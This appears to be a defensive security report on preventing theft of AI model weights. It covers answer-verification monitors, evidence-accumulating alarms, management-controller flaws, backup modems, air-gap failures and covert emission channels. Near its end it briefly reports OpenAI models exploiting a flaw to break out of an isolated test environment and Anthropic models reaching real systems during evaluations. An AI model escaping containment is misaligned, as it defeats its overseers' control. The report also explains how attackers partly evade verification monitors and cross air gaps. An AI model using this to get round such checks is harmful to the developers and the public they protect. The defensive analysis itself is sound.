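|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 200 | 13% |
| 4-fold | Developers already run models this way | 50 | 61% |
| 6.4-fold | Kim, on long tasks with a 27-billion-parameter model | 31 | 73% |
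| 16-fold | Brown and colleagues, roughly, on a short exam with a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 12.5 | 88% |
| 160-fold | Error in the weights only | 1.25 | 99% |

Even the well-supported sixfold figure is a problem for a company that relies on a cap alone. But all these ratios assume the weights start at 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 already uses about 4 bits, so reducing it to 2.5 bits would shrink the file from 1.56 TB to 875 GB, less than twofold. If the 2 TB in the example were already 4-bit weights, reducing them to 2.5 bits would shorten the theft from 200 days to about 125.

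A company could try to train its model so that the weights are harder to compress, but when Brown and colleagues did this, the thief's cost rose by only 3–10%. They also studied a scheme that periodically rearranges the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. They found that a capable thief could undo it. The other terms in the first formula offer more room for defence, especially the share of each answer that can hide stolen data.

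### Checking answers against the model

A language model's answer is almost entirely reproducible, although it looks random. The server picks each token from the model's probabilities using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed should get the same answer. A server that hides data in its answers must sometimes choose a different token, and a second, trusted server can detect the change.

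*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, implements this idea. One system logs every question, answer and seed. The trusted server takes a random sample from the log and works out which token the model should have produced at each position. This takes less compute than generating the answers, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. The sample can also be small. If 1% of messages hide data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

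However, two honest servers do not always produce the same output. Computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding, so two nearly tied tokens can change places. In the experiments, this happened at about 2% of positions. The check has to allow such differences, so a thief can hide data in them. If the check would accept n different tokens at a position, that position can carry no more than log₂ n bits of hidden data. For most positions n is 1, so they can't carry any.

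Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much hidden data a model's answers could still carry. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity was left for hidden data, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. They estimate that a two-day theft would instead take over a year.

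The paper gives two inconsistent false-alarm rates. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. For honest 500-token answers, the check would wrongly flag about five tokens per answer at the higher rate and one token per 20 answers at the lower rate.

The 200-fold slowdown assumes a thief who could otherwise fill every answer with stolen data. The thief in the example can use only 5%, so reducing that to 0.5% slows the theft tenfold, to 2,000 days without compression or 125 days with 16-fold compression. At a 1% daily chance of detection, the compressed theft would succeed 28% of the time instead of 88%. An attacker who actively works against the check can regain some of the lost speed. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports slowdowns of only 60- to 118-fold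 across six models, which would lengthen a two-day theft to four to eight months.

All of this depends on the trusted server being honest, and on the thief being unable to influence the seeds or know which answers the server will check. The log must also match what left the building, because an intruder who could send one answer and log another would pass every check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to secure the log. Devices on every outgoing cable would record a short mathematical fingerprint of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. They designed the system to verify international agreements on AI, and expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

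Checking answers after they are sent does not stop the data from leaving. The company could hold back each answer until it passes a check, but then it would have to check every answer, and customers would wait longer. If it doesn't hold answers back, it still needs a cap on outgoing data to stop thefts that would finish before anyone reacts.

### An alarm that accumulates evidence

A security team cannot decide when to act from flagged tokens alone, because honest servers produce some every day and a patient thief can make sure that no single answer looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with a running score that combines evidence from many answers. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the paper on checking answers.

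The score starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious deviation and 0 otherwise, and q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ, which is never negative, controls how strongly the score reacts and is set using only earlier answers. The system keeps seven such scores, each with a different minimum size for a suspicious deviation, and averages them.

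While the server is honest, A equals 1 no more often than q predicts, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem from 1939 then limits the chance that the score will ever reach 200 to one in 200, however long the system runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore set the alarm at 200. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, so the chance of any false alarm over the system's whole life is at most 1%. Without such a guarantee, a check that runs millions of times a day would sooner or later raise a false alarm.

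Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the alarm on four open models. For each model, they set up the alarm with 250 honest answers and then ran 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers. No honest stream set off the alarm. When the attacker did not know the seeds, the alarm caught the theft in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. In the same test, the earlier rule of flagging single tokens missed every one of these attacks and raised false alarms in all the honest streams. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues had left open how to combine flags over time, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to sound the alarm at the first token in the most serious category.

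An attacker who knows the seeds can make the deviations look more like ordinary rounding differences. The results then depend heavily on the model.

| Model | Leak, in bits per token | Streams in which the alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

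The last two models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Untampered copies of each gave different outputs three to four times as often as copies of the other two models, which makes theft harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, but the question matters because developers build many large models this way, including the largest K2-Horizon.

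In the example, 200 GB a day is about 100 billion tokens at two bytes each. A leak of 0.03 bits per token would carry about 380 MB a day. At that rate, sending the full 2 TB would take 14 years, and sending the version compressed 16-fold would take about 11 months. By then the company may well have a better model. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The alarm, like a cap, therefore protects the weights far better than the keys.

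A real theft would involve far more than 250 answers, so the alarm would have more evidence to examine. But the extra answers help only if the leak makes suspicious answers more common than q, and a thief who stays below q could continue indefinitely. The company could lower q by calibrating with more honest answers than the 125 that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used. It would have to recalibrate whenever it changed the model, the hardware or the serving software, or when customers began asking different kinds of questions. Each time, it would need to be sure that no intruder was already in the system.

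### Marks that identify a stolen copy

If the weights get out, the owner may want to prove that a copy is theirs and trace its source. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that makes tiny changes to the weights to encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the data centre. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single accelerator, so a company could give every server or business partner a differently marked copy. If Mistral had marked its copies this way, it might have been able to trace the leaked file to a particular customer.

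The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to remove it. They also report no test of whether it survives compression. This is a serious omission because they argue in the rest of the paper that a thief would compress the weights and then retrain the model on up to a billion tokens.

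Reading the watermark also requires access to the stolen weights, which a thief can keep private while selling access to the model. For such cases, Li proposes asking the model about obscure facts, because models that share weights tend to give the same wrong answers, while models trained separately make different mistakes. Li also cites work that embedded 24,576 secret fingerprints in a single model, which persisted after further training. Shared mistakes can suggest that two models have a common origin, but they cannot show which server the copy came from or when it left. Neither kind of evidence is available if a state runs the stolen model only on its own closed networks.

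## Do management controllers and hidden modems leave a way in?

A cap on outgoing data or an alarm on a model's answers protects only the links the defender has thought of. A thief could avoid both by using a server's management port. The defender ought to know about this port because it is in the server's manual, but Moore (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap* that network maps record what someone intended and almost never what exists. HD Moore co-founded runZero, a company that scans networks for forgotten devices, and has studied management controllers since 2013.

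### A second computer on the board

A management controller (BMC) is a complete computer with its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and it usually runs its own copy of Linux. According to Moore's August 2026 talk *Lights Out*, it starts when the server gets mains power, before the server itself starts, and stops only when that power is cut.

Administrators log in to a server's management controller to operate the server remotely. They can see its screen, type as if at its keyboard, and turn it on or off. They can also make a file appear to the server as a USB disk, then start the server from that disk and install a new operating system. An intruder with the same login could start the server from their own operating system and copy any unencrypted weights from its disks.

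Security software on the server runs inside the operating system, so it cannot detect a login to the controller, which runs outside it. Reinstalling the system or replacing the disks does not remove malware from the controller, because the controller's firmware is on a separate chip. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE servers in 2021, stayed on the controller by faking the installation of firmware updates.

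The intruder still leaves some traces, because restarting a server interrupts its work, and a laboratory would notice an accelerator tray dropping out of a training run. With some controllers, though, the intruder doesn't need to restart the server. In 2019 researchers used an older HPE controller to read encryption keys directly from the memory of a server that the NotPetya malware had locked.

On many servers, anyone with full rights over the operating system can also create an account on the management controller without knowing any of its passwords. An intruder who has broken into a server that holds weights might therefore use its controller to get onto the management network and bypass a cap on the front end.

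Some servers have a dedicated network port for the controller. On others, the controller shares the main network port, so one cable carries both kinds of traffic and the firewall rules written for the server also apply to the controller. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, explains how this sharing puts controllers on the internet by accident. If a controller's settings reset, it may request an address on whatever network the shared port is connected to, which is sometimes public.

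### A password check that gives too much away

Most administrators' tools can reach a controller through IPMI, a management protocol with a serious flaw in its login procedure. Anyone who supplies a valid username receives a hash, a code computed from the password, before proving they know it. They can't reverse the hash, but they can test guesses against it on their own hardware, where no lockout applies and the controller records no failed logins. Security researcher Dan Farmer published the flaw in 2013. The IPMI standard requires this behaviour, so a manufacturer can't remove it and still comply.

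The protection therefore depends on how many passwords an attacker has to try:

number of possible passwords = size of the alphabet ^ length

Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, prints a factory password of ten capital letters on each chassis. That allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports an estimate that eight graphics processors could try them all in about an hour. Trying every password of sixteen random capital letters would take the same processors about 35,000 years.

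The article describes a July 2026 scan in which the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers answering on the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out a password hash. Lava judged that about a third of the hashes could be cracked using public word lists or predictable factory password formats. It also tested two controllers at an American company that rents out accelerators, whose policy permitted such tests, and recovered both factory passwords. The rental company then closed the exposure. Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible, repeated its advice to change the factory password, and said it would consider longer factory passwords for future hardware.

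### Flaws in the firmware

AMI supplies controller firmware to many server makers, so one error can affect several brands. The best-known case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 that the security company Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025. The firmware trusted requests from the server it managed, but it identified them partly by a label that the sender could write, so an attacker could gain full control without a password.

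In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* calls it the first controller flaw on that list. Criminals had exploited other controller flaws earlier, since Moore's history includes ransomware attacks through controllers in 2018. Eclypsium names no victim, and the listing does not show whether anyone used the flaw against an AI company.

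AMI had a patch ready at disclosure, but customers had to wait for their server makers to adapt and distribute it. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the makers of affected servers. Eclypsium found just over 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the internet and expected many more to be reachable from inside company networks.

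NVIDIA had already examined AMI's firmware because its own DGX H100 systems rely on management controllers. Its researchers presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, they found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine. One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in, and the firmware lacked protections against such attacks that are standard on ordinary computers.

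The NVIDIA researchers also used the controller's remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started and get into its operating system without a password. The server's disk was unencrypted. They could also write to the chip that holds the server's startup settings and turn off Secure Boot, which is meant to block unapproved operating systems. NVIDIA helped AMI fix the flaws. The experiment is the best evidence here that someone who takes over a management controller can reach stored data, though the researchers were not trying to steal a model and did not have to hide from a security team.

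Signed firmware should stop an intruder from gaining permanent access, because the controller checks the manufacturer's digital signature before it installs an update. Supermicro's check had to be fixed three times, according to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026). Each update included a table listing which parts the signature covered, and the controller didn't check the table carefully enough. An attacker with administrator access could make the controller verify genuine code and then run altered code.

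Supermicro disclosed the first flaw in January 2025. Researchers at the security company Binarly got past the patch, and by September they had also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. They then defeated the patches for both. Supermicro released further patches in January 2026, and Binarly's Ivanov concluded that these fix the problem. Ivanov still had reservations, because Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys and because, on one product, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full rights might bypass them.

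### What Moore counted

Moore's August 2026 study is the broadest so far. The team scanned the public internet and compared the results with an anonymised sample of devices on the internal networks of runZero's customers.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices of all kinds | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Management controllers | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
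| Devices that give out a password hash | 23,288 (19%) | 61,817 (47%) |
| Easy to take over through flaws known before the study | 2,481 (2%) | 10,776 (8%) |
| Easy to take over once the new flaws are included | 28,785 (23%) | 38,119 (29%) |

The totals vary slightly between slides, and the public figures include about 28,000 devices that Moore's software classified as decoys and did not test. Without them, the share of easy targets on the internet is also about 29%, so the difference in the last row almost disappears. Internal networks still do much worse on password hashes.

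In a second talk that month, Moore used a broader definition that includes default and weak passwords. By that measure, the share of easy targets rose from 12% to 30% internally and from 8% to 21% on the internet. The estimate of how bad things were before the study therefore depends heavily on the definition, but the later figures are similar under both. None of these figures is specific to AI laboratories.

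The team confirmed 123 flaws, rated nine of them critical and 14 high, and drafted 35 advisories for eight manufacturers. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three manufacturers' software, let an attacker without one gain administrator access to the controller. Getting from the controller into the server itself was harder. On several models, the team succeeded only partly or had to use the controller's normal ability to choose the startup disk.

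Moore found these flaws with a lot of help from AI. In about a month, language models processed 38 billion tokens while the team unpacked and tested 282 versions of firmware from 40 manufacturers. When the team gave eight models the same HPE code, all eight found some of the flaws, but only one found certain others. The models also produced many false leads, and the records include 396 failed experiments. Presumably an intelligence agency could do the same work, as could a smaller group with enough expertise to sort the results, so it would be unwise to assume that only the most capable states know of unpatched controller flaws.

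Many of the flaws were still unpatched when Moore spoke. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI among those affected, along with the open-source firmware OpenBMC. Moore expects OpenBMC to become the usual choice and notes that NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies already use it. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's login procedure on 15 September.

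### Controllers in rented AI servers

Companies that rent out accelerators often give a customer a whole physical server. This removes the risk from other customers on the same machine, but it also gives the customer full control of the operating system and possibly a route to the server's management controller.

*Too Close to the Metal* (Katchinskiy and Kadkoda, 2026) describes how two Lava researchers rented such servers and reached systems that customers should never touch, including the server's controller, shared storage and the InfiniBand network. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 25 providers for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* and found that some had left their controller networks open to customers, which exposed information about other customers. Kerner adds that some controllers on servers with a million dollars' worth of accelerators had a web login that needed no password.

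These findings are more directly relevant to AI than the internet-wide counts, because the servers exist to run models. But the findings concern rental companies, and a laboratory with its own data centre may have better security. A researcher interviewed by Eclypsium suggests that attacks on controllers were slow to appear because large operators usually keep the controllers off their ordinary networks. An attacker then has to break into the management network first. Moore's internal sample shows that a private network offers little further protection once the attacker is inside.

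### Modems for use in an outage

Staff cannot use a management network if the equipment that connects them to it has failed. Many data centres therefore have a console server, which is cabled to the maintenance ports of switches and other machines. Some console servers contain a cellular modem, so that in an outage an engineer can connect through the mobile network and repair a switch without driving to the site.

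Such a modem is documented and useful, but its traffic bypasses the data centre's firewalls and cap. Moore's scan found 6,345 console servers on the public internet. The count does not show how many had modems, and a modem on a carrier's private network would not appear in it.

How much data a thief could send through the modem depends on what is connected to it. A common type of 4G modem uploads at up to 50 Mbit/s, which would move a terabyte in 44 hours. But a maintenance port often runs at 115,200 bit/s, which would take more than two years to move the same amount. The modem is a practical way to steal a large model only if the console server also has a fast connection to a network that can reach the weights. The maintenance port is still fast enough for stealing passwords and encryption keys.

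An operator can limit the risk by keeping the modem unpowered until someone on site switches it on. The outage then lasts until someone gets there, which partly defeats the modem's purpose. As a compromise, the operator can let the modem reach only the switches needed to restore service. The SL5 draft bans wireless parts inside a red zone, so the modem isn't allowed there.

### Undocumented radios in power equipment

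A modem that the owner did not order would be more alarming. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, and found that some contained communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of its two unnamed sources said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. In August, the US Federal Highway Administration warned of undocumented cellular radios in inverters and battery controllers used for roadside equipment.

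The reported finding is only that the devices contained parts their documents did not list, and the rest is inference. Reuters' sources said that someone could use the devices to get around a utility's firewalls and disrupt the grid, but they offered no public evidence that anyone had done so. They did not name the manufacturers or say how many units contained the parts. Manufacturers also have a possible innocent reason to include the parts, since they sell remote monitoring and may use the same circuit board for customers who did not ask for it. The US Department of Energy acknowledged that undisclosed functions might not be malicious.

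Nobody had named a specific product, so no manufacturer could respond to claims about one. China's embassy in Washington rejected the reports as a smear and objected to what it considered an overly broad idea of national security.

The reports are relevant to AI data centres, which use large batteries for backup power. A radio in a battery might let someone cut the power, but it has no direct access to model weights. It could help a thief only if the battery's monitoring system shared a network with machines that hold valuable data. Operators do connect power equipment to networks to monitor it, and Moore found 875 power distribution units on the public internet.

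### Finding and closing the forgotten links

Security agencies, manufacturers and researchers largely agree on how to protect controllers. Inspections and radio surveys add a check for parts that nobody declared.

| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate management network and dedicated ports | Keeps intruders on the main network away from the controllers | One captured controller may be able to attack the rest |
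| No internet exposure | Removes the easiest way in | A shared port can connect to the wrong network by mistake |
| Signed firmware with a hardware check | Blocks altered firmware | The check may contain errors, as Supermicro's did |
| Prompt patching | Removes known flaws | The patch may have to pass through the server maker |
| Component inspection | Finds parts missing from the documents | Taking equipment apart is slow, so buyers usually test samples |
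| Radio survey | Finds devices that are transmitting | A silent radio escapes notice |

Moore's first recommendation is to turn IPMI off and use Redfish, its web-based successor. This removes the password-hash problem and many of the newly found flaws. Redfish has had serious flaws too, including CVE-2024-54085, so it should also stay on the isolated network. Moore would also give each controller its own network segment, to stop an intruder from moving from one controller to another, and disable the channel that lets the server reconfigure its controller.

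The hardware check, or root of trust, is a part of the chip that verifies the firmware before it runs. Ivanov recommends enabling it where the chip supports it. It is not enough by itself, because one of Binarly's attacks on Supermicro's controllers worked even with it enabled.

For a radio survey, staff sweep the room with a spectrum analyser, a receiver that shows the strength of signals at each frequency, and look for transmissions they cannot account for. The highway agency recommended this in its warning. A sweep can miss a modem, which may transmit for only a few seconds a month or only when someone calls it. Permanent receivers catch more than an annual sweep, but phones and masts outside the building produce many similar signals. A buyer can make the search easier by running a sample of the equipment in a shielded room, where any cellular signal must come from the equipment.

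Shielding also works against radios that a survey has missed. A 4G device typically transmits at no more than 0.2 watts. The 100-decibel shielding that the SL5 draft requires around enclave racks would reduce that to 20 trillionths of a watt, even before distance weakened the signal further. The shielding would not help with batteries or inverters outside it, so their monitoring links need a separate network with no route to the weights.

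### Which view gains most

The flaws found in management controllers are the strongest evidence for cutting links. Manufacturers cannot fix the password flaw without departing from the IPMI standard, and Supermicro took a year to fix its update check. Isolating the controllers protects against both flaws without depending on a patch. It is also much less disruptive than isolating a public service, because no customer needs to reach a management controller.

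An air gap must also cover the management network and any backup modems, or the management controllers stay connected. Companies that use caps instead of an air gap must either isolate these links or cap each one.

Encrypting the weights adds a second barrier, because if an intruder boots the server into another operating system, the server should fail attestation and not receive the decryption key.

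Much of this evidence also supports the view that ordinary routes should be guarded first. Many of the controllers were exposed because of factory passwords and wrongly connected ports, and fixing these requires an accurate inventory more than a shielded building. A laboratory could begin that work immediately. The reports of undocumented radios support all four views less, because nobody has published enough about the devices to show what they were for.

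## Do air gaps hold in practice?

An air gap can fail even after a laboratory has isolated every management port and backup modem, usually because someone connects the isolated network to an outside one by mistake. Spies have also crossed air gaps many times with malware on USB drives. In experiments, researchers have made isolated computers leak data through radio noise, sound and heat.

### Accidental connections

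Many classified networks run software that constantly tests whether it can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks have about 300 unintended communication events a year, though it is unclear whether this estimate covers a single network or all of them. Still, the people who run classified networks probably have more practice at isolation than any AI company, so AI companies should expect similar accidents.

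A thief with malware already inside could use even a brief connection. A 1 Gbit/s link can carry 450 GB in an hour, about half of a copy of Kimi K3 compressed to 875 GB.

An attacker can also provoke the mistake. RAND describes an operation in which the attacker disrupts an important service, hoping that staff will hurriedly connect a debugging device to a system that should stay isolated. At SL5, RAND therefore wants a firm rule that nobody breaks the isolation to fix a fault, even while the system is down.

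In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking skills and found three incidents in which models had reached real outside systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company knew about the connection until the review.

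That search had missed some runs that had internet access. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, about six months before anyone noticed the problem. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and found no other case as serious.

These environments relied on software settings to keep them off the internet, so they were not strictly air-gapped. But plugging a cable into the wrong socket can similarly undo a physical air gap, and the network's owner may be just as confident that it is isolated.

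Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. In Anthropic's own tests, a monitor now ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets internet access. The company has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

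Checking the settings does not reveal unknown flaws in the software that enforces them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used such a flaw to break out of an isolated test environment.

### Testing the isolation

The automatic test on classified networks is sometimes called blue-dye testing. RAND also recommends a manual version, in which a team starts at the server holding the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out. People can try routes that a program cannot, such as walking out with a drive.

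The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires exfiltration tests too, but it lets each laboratory decide how often to run them. A brief daily test has about a 4% chance of catching an accidental connection that lasts an hour. A test every ten minutes should catch it, although a 1 Gbit/s link could carry 75 GB between tests. The hardware cap around the weight enclaves would reduce that loss, unless the accidental connection bypassed it.

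The automatic test can also miss a connection to something other than the internet, such as an ordinary office network. A laboratory therefore also needs to test for connections to its own less protected systems.

### Malware on USB drives

People still have to move updates and datasets into an isolated network and take results out. They often use USB drives, which can also carry malware. Typically, the malware infects an ordinary office computer and copies itself to a drive that someone later plugs into a computer on the isolated network. There it collects files and hides them on the drive, then sends them to the attacker when someone plugs the drive back into a connected computer.

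In 2021 ESET, a Slovak security company, published a study of 17 malware families that had crossed air gaps over 15 years. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows computers, and that four appeared in 2020. According to The Hacker News (2021), at least three quarters used malicious shortcut files or AutoRun, a Windows feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive. RAND notes that investigators suspect states were behind all 17. Almost half could carry commands in as well as data out, which let the attacker decide what to steal next.

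The real number is probably higher than ESET's count, because malware that targets air-gapped networks can stay hidden for years. The earliest known sample, from the USBStealer family, dates from 2005, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody publicly described it in detail until 2014. ESET also counted only malware that maintained an offline connection between the attacker and the isolated network. In *RAMBO* (2024), Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University uses a broader definition and counts more than 25 kinds. One of them, Agent.BTZ, reportedly reached classified US Department of Defense networks.

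New cases have appeared since ESET's study. Guri mentions malware that the security company Kaspersky discovered in August 2023 and attributed to the espionage group APT31. The malware also used infected USB drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes an ESET report on another group, GoldenJackal, which stole data from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions.

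None of these accounts mentions the theft of an AI model. AI servers mostly run Linux, so the malware in ESET's study would not work on them unchanged, but a state that can write such malware for Windows can presumably write it for Linux. Storage capacity would not be an obstacle, since a 2 TB drive can hold all of Kimi K3.

The SL5 draft lets its couriers use this route. RAND's stricter rules require several people to approve each transfer and limit the storage device's capacity to 1% of the size of the full weights. For Kimi K3 that would be 15.6 GB, which would allow a DVD but rule out many ordinary USB sticks. RAND also limits the total data leaving the isolated network by all routes to 50 GB a month. At that rate, moving Kimi K3's weights out would take 31 months, or about 18 months if they were compressed to 875 GB. This limit does not apply to weights inside the secure devices that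 RAND wants for models in public use.

RAND suggests optical discs for these transfers. A finalized write-once disc is also safer than a USB drive for bringing data in, because malware on the isolated machine cannot add stolen files to it.

Blocking unused USB ports and turning off AutoRun close some of the easiest routes. Updates also help, but isolated computers tend to get them late because someone has to carry them in. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits.

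Drives can also leak data without malware. According to RAND, an employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street in 2017. The device held the airport's confidential security measures, which encryption would have protected.

### Signals from cables, memory and speakers

A wire carrying a rapidly changing electric current acts as an antenna and gives off radio waves. The wires between a computer's memory and processor carry data in time with a clock, so they radiate at around the clock's frequency. For one common type of memory, that is about 2,400 MHz, within the main Wi-Fi band. A loudspeaker can play tones too high for people to hear, and fans and power supplies make noise that software can vary. Malware can change a part's workload to make such signals stronger and weaker in a pattern that encodes data, which a nearby receiver can decode.

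*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compares the rates from earlier experiments with its own. The table below shows the highest rate the paper reports for each method, and Guri's results for RAMBO at three distances. Guri's group developed all of these methods except CASPER and SPECTER.

| Method | Source of the signal | Receiver | Rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
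| BitWhisper | Processor heat | Temperature sensor | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| SPECTER | USB power control | Someone watching a USB mouse | 1 bit/s | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| MAGNETO | Processor's magnetic field | Sensor in a phone | 5 bit/s | 51 seconds | 51,000 years |
| CASPER | Internal speaker | Microphone | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 13,000 years |
| MOSQUITO | Speakers | Other speakers or headphones | 166 bit/s | 1.5 seconds | 1,500 years |
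| USBee | USB data connection | Software-controlled radio | 640 bit/s | 0.4 seconds | 400 years |
| PowerHammer | Mains current | Sensor on the power line | 1,000 bit/s | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |
| RAMBO | Memory | Radio 7 m away | 100 bit/s | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| RAMBO | Memory | Radio 4.5 m away | 200 bit/s | 1.3 seconds | 1,270 years |
| RAMBO | Memory | Radio 3 m away | 1,000 bit/s | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |

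The fastest of these methods are only as fast as the covert channel in the earlier table of transfer times, so they could leak a key but not the weights of a large model. Many of RAND's experts also thought emissions were too slow for stealing full weights but practical for stealing the keys that unlock them.

Some methods use frequencies that ordinary phones and laptops can receive, so the attacker does not need special equipment near the target. In *AIR-FI*, Guri (2020) made a computer without Wi-Fi hardware produce signals in the Wi-Fi band, which devices several metres away could receive. The program needed no administrator rights and worked from inside a virtual machine. The attacker would still have to hack a nearby phone or laptop to make it pick up the signal. An earlier method, GSMem, sends data to nearby phones on cellular frequencies.

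All the methods in the table need malware on the air-gapped computer, so an attacker has to cross the gap once before using any of them. Guri tested RAMBO on three desktop computers, and a hall full of busy servers would probably produce more interference. Even in those tests, 2–4% of the bits arrived wrong at the highest speed. At that rate, a 256-bit key would arrive with about eight errors, so the malware would have to repeat the message or use an error-correcting code.

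SPECTER, the newest result in the table, is slow and easy to notice. The malware needs administrator rights to control the USB device. It may trigger on-screen notifications, make a phone repeatedly start and stop charging, or switch a mouse light on and off. The researchers also received its radio signals, but only with an antenna touching the USB cable.

In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) sent data in the opposite direction, by radio to an ordinary microcontroller board that had no radio. They reached speeds of up to 100 kbit/s and distances of tens of metres. The board's wiring and voltage-measuring circuits picked up the signal. This method also needs malicious code on the device and does not take data out, but it could let an attacker send new instructions to malware that an air gap would otherwise cut off.

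### When the stolen model is small

Covert channels are a greater threat to small sets of weights. A company may adapt an open model with LoRA, a training method that changes only a small part of the weights. A thief can download the original model and needs to steal only the changes. If those took up 20 MB, a channel at 1,000 bit/s could send them in 44 hours.

A thief might not need malware to get information across an air gap. *Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, leaked information about a language model through emissions that researchers could detect at a distance. The card gives off these emissions in normal use. The result suggests a risk to small adaptations of open models more than to complete large models.

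*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) covers a different threat, a chip that its manufacturer has secretly altered. The chip hides one byte of the model at the start of each normal Wi-Fi message, and an eavesdropper within Wi-Fi range collects the bytes. With a stable, fast connection, the largest of the four models tested would leak within two hours. The demonstration did not include a working AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights separately.

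This attack uses a device that already has Wi-Fi, so it does not cross an air gap. It is also too slow to be practical for large models. Even at 10,000 Wi-Fi messages a second, sending Kimi K3 at one byte per message would take about five years.

### Have spies used covert channels?

No malware has been publicly confirmed to use the radio, sound or heat methods in the table to steal data from an air-gapped network. RAND lists badBIOS, malware that its discoverer suspected in 2013 of communicating by sound, but other researchers never confirmed this. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses these methods, because USBStealer escaped public attention for nine years and leaves more traces than a brief radio signal. But USB drives carry far more data, so spies who can use them have little reason to choose these methods.

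Spies have exploited unintentional emissions. RAND cites an operation that used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine. The United States has known of such leaks since the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on them appeared in 1985.

### Shielding, distance and keys in hardware

Shielding works well against radio signals. In Guri's tests, RAMBO's signal was 38 decibels stronger than the background noise at half a metre and 8 decibels stronger at seven metres. The SL5 draft's rack shielding would reduce the signal to far below that noise, even at half a metre.

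MAGNETO and a related method called ODINI send data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, using magnetic fields that pass through it. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) uses sound from a screen to leak data from a computer without loudspeakers. Distance helps because most of these signals fade quickly, and the full title of *COVID-bit* (2022) includes the advice to stay at least two metres from an air-gapped computer.

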